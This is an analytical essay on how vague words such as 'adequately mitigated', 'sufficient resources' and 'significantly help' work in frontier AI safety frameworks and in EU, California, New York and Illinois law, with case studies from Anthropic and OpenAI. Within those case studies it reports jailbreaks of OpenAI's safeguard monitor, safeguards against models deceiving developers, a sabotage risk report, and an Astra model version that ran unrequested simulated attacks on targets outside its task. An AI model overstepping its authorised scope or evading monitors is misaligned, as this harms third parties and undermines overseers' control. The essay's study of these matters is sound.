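Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a new risk tier using test scores fixed beforehand, outside evidence such as expert consultations, and "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The scores are not in the framework. OpenAI decides whether it can accept the residual risk by considering the scale and probability of harm, the sufficiency of its safeguards and "appropriate safety margins".

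A safety margin is the distance from a limit. A rope that breaks at three tonnes has a wide margin when it lifts one tonne, and anyone who knows both figures can check this. OpenAI publishes neither the limit nor the distance, so outsiders can't tell whether its margins are wide.

The tiers vary in quality. Those for cyber offence and for chemical and biological weapons describe fairly specific abilities. The top cyber tier, for example, includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Most of the tiers for loss of control are "exploratory". Harmful manipulation has no tiers, because OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release deals with it better than tests before release. That may be true, but it means there is no published point of comparison for the company's judgement that such a risk is acceptable.

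OpenAI's commitment to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable is more useful than these phrases suggest, because the record includes "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". If OpenAI wrote that the justification would fail once attackers could bypass the filter in under a day, later events could show that it had failed, whatever "acceptable" meant.

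OpenAI may also have decided more than the public document shows. For European purposes, OpenAI calls the document a "publicly available summary" of its safety and security framework. Under the Code, the AI Office should have access to the full version, which could contain numerical criteria. For California, the published document is the framework the company must comply with, so its wording matters more.

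### Who settles the open words

In every one of these regimes, the company interprets the words first. The regimes differ in who can overrule it.

In Europe, the AI Office can assess whether a provider complies with the Act. Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. In doubtful cases, signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. This resembles how a judge handles Hart's example of vehicles in the park, and it makes clever readings of "appropriate" harder to defend.

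California gives its regulator a smaller role. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, but it cannot rule that a safeguard is inadequate. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and a court then decides. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that enforcement will depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". This is a little harsh, since companies must also publish their frameworks and summaries of their assessments, but a published summary is unlikely to reveal what the company left out.

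Large developers in California and New York must normally submit summaries of risks from internal use every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule. In California the developer specifies that schedule, while in New York the developer requests one and must get the agreement of an office created within the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The word "reasonable" is equally vague in both laws, but in New York the office, rather than the company, decides what it means.

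The New York office can also make rules to implement the RAISE Act. It could probably specify what it means to describe a framework "in detail", for instance by requiring companies to publish the test scores that trigger their thresholds. It would have more trouble requiring a minimum level of safety, because the Act does not impose one.

From 2028, Illinois will also require each large developer to hire an independent third-party auditor every year to report whether it has "substantially complied" with the law, including the requirement to comply with its own framework. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, which addresses much of ARI's complaint. But the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, and the law does not require an opinion on whether the framework was good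 enough. If the company promises "appropriate" safeguards in its framework, the auditor must either decide what is appropriate or accept the company's view. Companies must publish the reports with redactions, so auditors' interpretations could gradually give the word a more definite meaning, although no auditor has to follow another's.

### Why a vaguer promise is harder to break

All three state laws require large developers to comply with their own frameworks and allow penalties if they don't. A company that once faced only some criticism for abandoning a promise may now have to defend itself in court. This benefits the public, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

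Suppose two companies use filters that each let through 3% of dangerous requests. One promised in its framework to let through no more than 1%, and the other promised "appropriate filtering". The state needs only a single test report to prove that the first company broke its promise. To prove the same of the second, it must persuade a court that 3% was inappropriate, while the company's engineers testify that it was normal. The first company faces the penalty even though its filter is no worse and its promise was more useful, so its lawyers would probably advise it to delete the number.

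The penalty itself is too small to explain much caution, because California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the duty covers. However, the law doesn't define a single violation, so a filter that misses its limit for a month might count as one violation or many. A court's finding could also damage the company's reputation and help others who want to sue it.

These laws don't explain every weakened promise. xAI changed "would" to "may" in its framework before California's governor had signed SB 53. OpenAI's decision to separate its legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, from its Preparedness Framework fits the incentive better, though it isn't proof of the company's motives. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If only the *Frontier Governance Framework* is binding in California,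 there is no penalty for breaking those further promises. The state could argue that both documents meet SB 53's definition of a framework, which is "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI also says that the two "together describe" its practices. A court could reasonably rule either way.

The laws limit companies' use of vague wording in two ways. First, a company can face a penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document", and a framework that said only "we take appropriate measures" would hardly describe how the company defines its thresholds. Second, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This addresses a real gap, since Google DeepMind and xAI drew criticism for weakening their frameworks without giving a justification. A smaller gap remains because SB 53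 does not specify which version binds the company before it publishes the new text. A company might weaken a threshold, release a model the next day and publish the change four weeks later.

### What courts have when they apply "reasonable care"

A lawyer might find the worry about vague words excessive. Courts have applied "reasonable care" to drivers, surgeons and builders for generations without a formula, and people have mostly learned what it requires. On this view, "adequately mitigated" will acquire a meaning in the same way, and setting a number too early would only hinder that.

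The comparison shows that a vague duty can work, but AI regulation largely lacks the stream of disputes and published decisions that Hart's account relied on. In negligence law, injured people have a reason to sue. They can demand documents from the other side and call expert witnesses, who can compare one surgeon with thousands of others. But only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and they change their methods every few months. The state laws also exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The New York and Illinois laws expressly create no private right to sue over violations, and in California only the Attorney General can recover the penalties.

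The timing also differs, because a negligence court usually rules after an accident. That is tolerable for hazards such as icy pavements, but if a risk could kill thousands of people at once, somebody has to decide whether the safeguards are adequate before the first case reaches court.

The state laws also don't impose a general duty of care. California's legislature wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", and New York's used the same words, but both put them in the introductory findings rather than the duties. When the state sues a company for breaking its framework, the court asks whether the company did what it wrote, which is a separate question from whether a careful company would have written something stricter.

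That question can still come before a court in other kinds of cases. All three laws leave duties under other law in place, so someone whose injury a model helped cause could bring an ordinary negligence claim. Competitors' frameworks might then be evidence of what careful companies do, which would make a precise framework useful to people outside the company that wrote it.

A second route doesn't require an injury. The state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. If a company announced that its safeguards were adequate when its own testers had bypassed them in half of their attempts, a court would have to decide whether any reasonable company could have called them adequate, and its answer would guide other companies. The state would first have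 to learn about the tests. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they tell the Attorney General, provided they have "reasonable cause" to believe the company has broken the law.

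## What happened when companies had to apply the words to real models

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly had to decide whether a model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough, without waiting for a court to interpret these words. When they could not tell whether a model needed stronger safeguards, they usually added them. An outsider could have predicted this from their published rules, but it would have been much harder to predict which safeguards they would accept as sufficient or how long the rules would last.

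### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, all its models ran under ASL-2, the baseline. ASL-3 adds stronger protection against people misusing a model to build weapons and against non-state attackers stealing a copy of it.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 14 May 2025. It required ASL-3 for any model that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy CBRN weapons. The policy did not define "significantly", but if Anthropic could not show that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

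The policy was more exact about when to test. A model needed a full assessment if it had at least four times the effective compute of the last model Anthropic had fully assessed, or if six months' worth of improvements had accumulated. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains from better methods. Anthropic counted the six months by the calendar because it had no way of measuring the improvements. Staff could use these thresholds to tell when a test was due, but not to decide how much help was significant.

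The evidence on Claude Opus 4 was inconclusive. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed ASL-3, although it had ruled out the need for anything stronger. Anthropic had earlier concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3, but warned that models in the near future might.

Anthropic made the decision itself, releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. The new safeguards included programs that check requests and answers for help with CBRN weapons, more than 100 security controls, and a limit on how fast data can leave the company's secure computers, which works because a model is a very large file. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started this work before any of its models needed it, which made the default much easier to follow.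 A company without finished safeguards would have had to delay its launch, giving it a reason to find its model "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

It is hard to tell whether Anthropic was following its policy or going beyond it. The company wrote that it "proactively decided" to use ASL-3, and that the policy lets it apply a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. But if it could not show that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold, the policy required ASL-3. The difference affects when Anthropic may remove the safeguards, which it said it might do if it concluded that Opus 4 "has not surpassed" the threshold. A model just short of the threshold has not surpassed it, but it isn't sufficiently far below it either, so the policy would still require ASL-3.

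Anthropic also narrowed the standard in the month it first had to meet it. Earlier versions explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. In its policy changelog, Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision. That may be fair, but anyone who had read the policy in April would have expected protection against more people.

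An outsider who knew the default could have predicted that doubt about a model would lead to ASL-3, and the warning about Sonnet 3.7's successors suggested that this would happen soon. But they would have needed the test results and Anthropic's own idea of "sufficiently far" to predict that the doubt would apply to Opus 4 but not Sonnet 4.

### The "zone of ambiguity"

Nine months later, when it announced version 3 of the policy on 24 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. In biology, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

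Most of this is uncertainty, which better tests would reduce, rather than ambiguity in the strict sense. But "significantly help" is also vague, and no test can fix that. The largest published experiment on the question has both problems.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using materials chosen to be safe. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

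The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it. The researchers had expected far more successes, planning for rates of about 40% and 19%. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

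The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At the bottom of that range, AI reduces a novice's chance of success by about a quarter, and at the top, AI more than doubles it. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

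Even an exact figure would not settle whether AI "significantly" helps. If the true ratio were 1.42 and ten novices in a hundred could succeed at a task without AI, about fourteen would succeed with it. Whether four extra people in a hundred is significant depends on what they could do with the skill, and Hong and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on how much help for novices is meaningful.

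"Significant" also has a technical meaning in statistics, where it describes a result that chance alone would rarely produce. The trial found no significant difference in this sense on its main measure, but a trial with few successes can miss a large effect. A drafter could remove the ambiguity by choosing the statistical meaning, but this would make a poor safety threshold because whether a model crossed it would depend partly on how many people the researchers recruited.

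The trial also covered only part of what Anthropic's threshold describes. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did not combine the tasks into a complete project.

Anthropic said it had supported an "extensive wet-lab trial" and called the results ambiguous. It did not name the trial, but it probably meant this one. Hong and colleagues published their paper six days before Anthropic's announcement and thanked four Anthropic employees for help with the study's design. They also thanked staff at five other AI companies, so the match is not certain. The trial fits Anthropic's complaint that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Participants used Opus 4 and other models from mid-2025, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 by the time the paper appeared.

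Anthropic had similar trouble with a threshold that seems more concrete, the ability to "fully automate" the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. Although the threshold names a particular job, the company still needs a way to test whether a model can do all of it.

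### What replaced the promise to pause

Anthropic responded by rewriting the policy. Version 2.2 had described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". In version 3, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company commits itself to delay in only two situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
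- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own measures reduce risk at least as well as theirs.

Neither situation can arise if even one close competitor has weak safeguards. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but outsiders can't rely on that because it doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing.

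Version 3 also separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry. The company now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. Its main justification is that if careful companies stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another reason: Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one could have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. That incentive is most dangerous in the zone of ambiguity, where a company could honestly decide either way.

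The new version still depends on vague qualifiers. Staff used to judge whether the remaining risk was "acceptable", and now they must also judge whether the argument for safety is "strong". Anthropic concedes that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and suggests that outside bodies should ultimately judge which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. The policy requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information.

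Anthropic quickly fixed an ambiguity in its definition of "highly capable" by rewording it, but a vague phrase like "strong argument" can't be fixed so easily. In version 3.0, a model was highly capable if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer to the rate of AI progress or to researchers' productivity, and that a model might double one without doubling the other. About five weeks later, Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of progress.

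Readers of version 2.2 could not have predicted which promises would survive. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments and had said so. He also accepts that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Anthropic changed the policy before reaching the higher levels that worried it, and it published its reasons. But a conditional promise is worth much less if a company can withdraw it as the condition approaches. By July 2026, the policy had reached version 3.4, its fifth version in under five months.

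### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed clause

OpenAI had to apply version 2 of its Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. Under the framework, a model has "High" cybersecurity capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The model's safeguards must then meet the "sufficiently minimize" standard.

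OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model, describes three cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach the required level on all of them. On the most realistic test, a set of attacks on simulated networks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It still treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

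The evidence on safeguards was mixed. In tests with earlier models, testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the program that monitors conversations and found six complete universal jailbreaks, methods that work across many harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours that worked on about 78% of the requests in a test set, with up to 200 attempts per request. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor also missed about 11% of the model's dangerous answers.

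OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group drew on a longer internal report and found that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. OpenAI explained publicly that new jailbreaks would be hard to find, that it would still be monitoring anyone who found one, and that it could quickly fix any that became public. This may well be right, because the monitor is only one of several safeguards. But a reader of the framework could not have known in advance that "sufficiently minimize" allowed for a universal jailbreak that took ten hours to develop.

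The public dispute was about another clause, which covers safeguards against misalignment. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against their intentions while the company uses it internally. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating should have triggered them and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the group also accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own framework.

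OpenAI denied this. It said the clause applies only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. Let H(m) mean that a model has High cybersecurity capability, L(m) that it has long-range autonomy, and G(m) that it needs safeguards against misalignment. The Midas Project read the clause as

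H(m) → G(m)

and OpenAI says it meant

(H(m) ∧ L(m)) → G(m)

If the clause has both readings, OpenAI could have removed the ambiguity with a few extra words. The company said in the system card that the clause was "ambiguous" and promised to make it more explicit. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that it didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the clause was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

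OpenAI's reading has another problem, because the company had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. Yet in the same system card, OpenAI describes the model's cybersecurity results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". American government testers also found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. These findings make it harder to assume that the model lacked long-range autonomy, though they don't prove that it could have sabotaged OpenAI's work.

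OpenAI treated uncertainty about two capabilities in opposite ways. It added cybersecurity safeguards because it could not rule out High capability in that area, but it did not require misalignment safeguards because its tests had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. It probably could not have ruled out long-range autonomy either.

This choice mattered because OpenAI did not claim that its existing measures would have satisfied the clause. Its monitoring of internal use checked the model's work only afterwards, which OpenAI said would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks.

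An outsider reading the framework would probably have expected OpenAI to require the misalignment safeguards, since the company accepts that the wording could give that impression. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (July 2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented these safeguards.

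### Astra and the missing Critical standard

For models at "Critical", the level above High, version 2 of the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. "Halt" is clear, but the framework did not contain a Critical standard. "Specified" also leaves unclear who must approve the safeguards, whether OpenAI must publish them, and whether they must be working before development resumes.

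On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Under the rule OpenAI had used for GPT-5.3-Codex, this doubt was already enough to treat Astra as Critical. OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. Four days earlier, it had started its largest planned reinforcement learning training run, which it had kept on hold. It is unclear whether OpenAI regarded either pause as the halt its framework required or as a separate response to the break-in at Hugging Face.

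OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The decision fell under version 2, which has no published Critical standard to compare these restrictions with. In practice, the standard seems to have been OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards were sufficient.

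A reader who took the 2025 text at face value would have expected development to stop until OpenAI had a Critical standard, and might reasonably have expected to see that standard. The series of partial pauses followed by a staged release would have been hard to predict from the text. OpenAI may have written a detailed standard for internal use, so it could have followed the clause exactly, but outsiders would not be able to tell.

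Later in September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision shows that an unpublished standard can stop a release even when the company has a commercial reason to go ahead.

"Reliably" doesn't show where the limit is, because it could mean 99% of the time or 99.999%. The original Astra had a similar fault in a UK government test, which The Next Web described in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2% of runs, a pre-release version with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off carried out an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside its task. OpenAI released Astra but shelved its successor. Without a published failure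 rate and limit, outsiders can't tell whether the successor was much worse or OpenAI had become stricter.

### What a few self-reported cases can show

These cases show that vague commitments can affect what companies do, because Anthropic added safeguards to a model that might not have needed them. They cannot show how often this happens, because they come from only two companies, which supplied most of the evidence themselves. If a company quietly decides that its model is "sufficiently far below" a threshold, outsiders may never learn that the case was close.

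Self-reported breaches are also likely to involve exact rules. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in 2024, it found it had finished one set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Staff could detect this by comparing dates, but they had no similar way to check whether they had accepted slightly more than an "acceptable" level of risk. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. It also found false precision in the policy, which had mentioned a sixfold safety buffer between tests even though the company's methods could not predict capabilities well enough to establish one.

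Motives also complicate the evidence. Companies look good when they announce extra caution, so these announcements deserve some scepticism. Admissions that thresholds are ambiguous are usually more credible, but Anthropic's also helped to justify a policy with fewer binding promises. Hong and colleagues provide some independent support for Anthropic's admission, at least in biology. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund their trial, but the funders had no authority over its design.

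The Midas Project argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies seem to set aside their safety commitments when these conflict with releasing a model. The group looks for violations, so it is more likely to notice decisions that support this view than decisions that count against it, such as the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

The most reliable evidence comes from comparing what a company published before a decision with how it interpreted that text afterwards. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, readers can make this comparison with little trust in either side, because OpenAI conceded that its framework could be read as its critics had read it.

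## "Sufficient resources": the hardest term to check from outside

Readers could judge the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute for themselves because OpenAI had published the disputed clause and many of its test results. They can't judge whether companies have kept their promise in the Seoul commitments to assign "sufficient resources" to safety, because companies rarely publish how many people, how much computing power or how much time the work gets. OpenAI did publish a figure in 2023, but outsiders still argued about what the company was obliged to provide.

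### An input measured against an unclear goal

"Sufficient resources" is harder to check from outside than "adequately mitigated" because it describes what a company puts in rather than the result. An outsider with access to a model can attack its safeguards and count how often they fail, but can't tell from using the model how many people tested it or whether they had to stop early.

How much is sufficient also depends on the goal. In paragraph VI of AGORA's copy of the text, companies promise "sufficient resources to do so", where "do so" means keeping the promises in paragraphs I to V. Those include keeping severe risks adequately mitigated, so a company that sets itself a low standard of mitigation needs fewer people to meet it.

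If a model has one serious flaw and each week of a tester's work has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance of missing it after n weeks is 0.9ⁿ. Seven weeks of work give a slightly better than even chance of finding the flaw, but a 90% chance takes 22 weeks and a 99% chance takes 44. If the flaw is harder to find, with a 5% chance per week, a 99% chance takes 90 weeks. To say how much testing is sufficient, a company therefore has to decide what chance of missing a flaw it will accept and know how productive its testers are. The commitments don't specify an acceptable chance, and the company can only estimate its testers' productivity.

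The promise in paragraph V to "continually invest" in this work rules out stopping, but a company could keep it with a very small budget.

The companies did promise some openness about resources, because the duty of public transparency in paragraph VII covers paragraph VI. But a breakdown of computing power probably falls under paragraph VII's exception for sensitive commercial information, since it could help a rival estimate the size of the next model. The number of people who test for biological risks is much less sensitive, so a company would have more trouble justifying keeping it secret.

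### Who decides how much is enough

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, gives its Responsible Scaling Officer the job of overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources". The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", and so decides what "sufficient" means. Staff who disagree can raise their concerns with others, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer.

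Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety work would "otherwise be challenging to appropriately prioritize and resource", partly because it can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. To address this, the company publishes goals and reports whether it has met them. In April 2026, it announced that it had launched a set of ambitious security research projects, as planned, and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Public reporting puts some pressure on managers to fund the work, but a company can meet a goal of launching a project whether it assigns three people or thirty.

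The current, second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes the chief executive, or someone he designates, responsible for "resourcing the implementation" of the framework, with no qualifier such as "sufficient". The Safety Advisory Group may recommend longer-term investments but can't order them, so Coggins and colleagues read the clause as leaving the level of resourcing to the chief executive alone. Leaving out the qualifier makes the duty weaker without making it more exact, as with the bare duty to "mitigate" in the AI Act.

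Under OpenAI's framework, large investments in safety research, operations and security must be in place by the time a model reaches the Critical level for AI self-improvement, so the company needs to have made "significant progress" on them by the High level. A budget that would have been sufficient two years before a dangerous model arrives may be useless two months before, because there is too little time left to hire people.

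The EU Code of Practice is more specific. It calls for resources "appropriate" to the systemic risk, and ASIS, an association of security professionals, lists the kinds that risk managers must have: human, financial and computational resources, and access to information and knowledge. The list sets no amounts, but it makes some failures obvious, such as a company that employs forty safety researchers and gives them no computing power for their experiments. It omits time and authority, so a well-staffed team with plenty of computing power might still get the model three days before launch, or have no power to delay the release.

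Advisera's *Technical and methodological requirements referred to in Article 2 of this Regulation* reproduces a 2024 European cybersecurity regulation with a similar clause. A company's security policy must include a commitment to provide "appropriate resources", including the necessary staff, finance, processes and tools. An inspector can easily check that the policy contains this commitment, but that doesn't establish whether the company provides the resources.

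The EU Code's main advantage is that outsiders can ask for the figures. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers, which include requests for information, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Anthropic's rules for outside review of its Risk Reports are more restrictive. The reports do not need a separate entry for staff or computing power, although they must cover any other considerations material to the analysis. Reviewers may not publish confidential details, and cost is one of the policy's examples of such details.

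### OpenAI's promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. The company gave the project four years and promised it 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". This promise was far more definite than "sufficient resources", and OpenAI had an obvious commercial use for the same chips.

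Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Fortune then reported, citing several people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. These people also said the company had never made clear how to calculate the share.

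To see how much this matters, let the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 be enough for 100 units of work a year, and let the company's total double every year after that. (The real figures are private.) Over four years, the company would then have 100, 200, 400 and 800 units, or 1,500 altogether. The promise could mean any of the following:

| Reading of "20%" | Units in each of the four years | Total | Share of all compute over four years |
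|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 capacity, every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| A fifth of one year's 2023 capacity, spread evenly | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| The same amount, mostly at the end | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 20 | 1.3% |
| A fifth of whatever the company has each year | 20, 40, 80, 160 | 300 | 20% |

The words "secured to date" rule out the last reading, though many people probably understood it that way when they heard that OpenAI would spend 20% of its compute on safety. The other three fit the announcement, and the largest implies four times as much compute as the smallest. Under the third, the company could give the team almost nothing for three years without breaking its word. The four years do not end until July 2027, so a stubborn defender could still say that the promise is not yet due.

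"Secured" is unclear as well. It might cover only chips already running, or also chips a supplier had promised to deliver later. The announcement also did not specify what counted as spending compute on the problem. OpenAI dedicated the 20% to "this effort", which could include safety work by other teams. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it easier to control and to sell, so a generous count could include some ordinary product development. The company could also count chips it offered the team when nobody else wanted them.

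Most of these gaps are ambiguities that a longer announcement could have removed, for example by specifying a number of chip-hours per quarter for named teams and requiring an auditor to confirm the total. The 20% figure made the input more definite, but nobody had shown that it was enough to control such systems, and these details would not have changed that.

The number was still useful because people who knew the team's budget could compare it with the published figure, and by Fortune's account the shortfall was large. Outsiders could have discounted Leike's complaint alone, since research teams may always want more chips. The evidence comes from anonymous sources whose records the public can't check, and it doesn't show which reading OpenAI intended. But refusing the team's requests while it was far below 20% is at least hard to reconcile with the impression the announcement gave.

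### The questions American prosecutors ask

Prosecutors at the US Department of Justice face the same problem when a company's employees commit a crime. In deciding whether to charge the company and how severely to punish it, they consider whether it had a serious compliance programme, the staff and procedures meant to prevent such crimes. The department's guidance, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, tells them to ask whether the programme is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively". It disclaims any rigid formula and gives no ratio of compliance staff to employees or of compliance spending to revenue.

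The guidance breaks the phrase into smaller questions. Prosecutors ask whether there are enough staff to audit the company's work, analyse the results and act on them. They ask whether compliance officers have the right experience, can get the data they need and can reach the board directly. They also ask whether the company has ever refused these officers' requests for resources, and why. The September 2024 edition adds a comparison between the technology a company uses to pursue business and the technology it uses to detect risks.

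These questions are easier to answer than "Was it enough?" because most of them concern events and documents. A refused request usually leaves an email, and a reason such as "we need the money for the product launch" is informative even if nobody knows the ideal budget. The comparison with the rest of the business also accounts for the firm's size. A fifty-person firm may reasonably track its risks on a spreadsheet, but a bank that trades with the latest software should explain why it monitors its traders with a spreadsheet.

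Prosecutors still have to weigh the answers, and two of them could reach different verdicts on the same facts, so the questions aren't a formalisation in the strict sense. They work tolerably well because a company under investigation has a strong reason to cooperate, and prosecutors can compel evidence if it doesn't. Prosecutors also start with a known offence and can ask which missing person or tool would have caught it. Someone assessing an AI company before anything has gone wrong has no such starting point.

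### Four figures and how to meet them without improving safety

Outsiders who can't ask such questions have to rely on what they can count. Headcount is the most obvious measure, but it depends on how the company defines safety staff. It could double the figure by reclassifying its content moderators, or hire many junior researchers and give none of them access to its best models.

Reorganisations make resources even harder to track. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) named its preparedness team among those responsible for the work. The Russian technology site iXBT, citing the Financial Times, reported that the company disbanded that team in late July 2026 and divided its work on biological and cyber risks among other teams (*OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ*, 2026). The number of people doing the work might have fallen,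 stayed the same or risen, but outsiders no longer have a named team to count.

A share of compute looks more objective, but a company can meet it by running wasteful experiments. The share also depends on which total it is measured against. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Overhead is normally a proportion of the monitored work, so this figure is hardly comparable with the 20% from 2023. It also measures the resources the monitoring uses, and an inefficient monitor could use more while catching less. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is also increasing its compute for understanding how its systems reason and act. The increase is welcome, but without a starting figure it could be almost any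 size.

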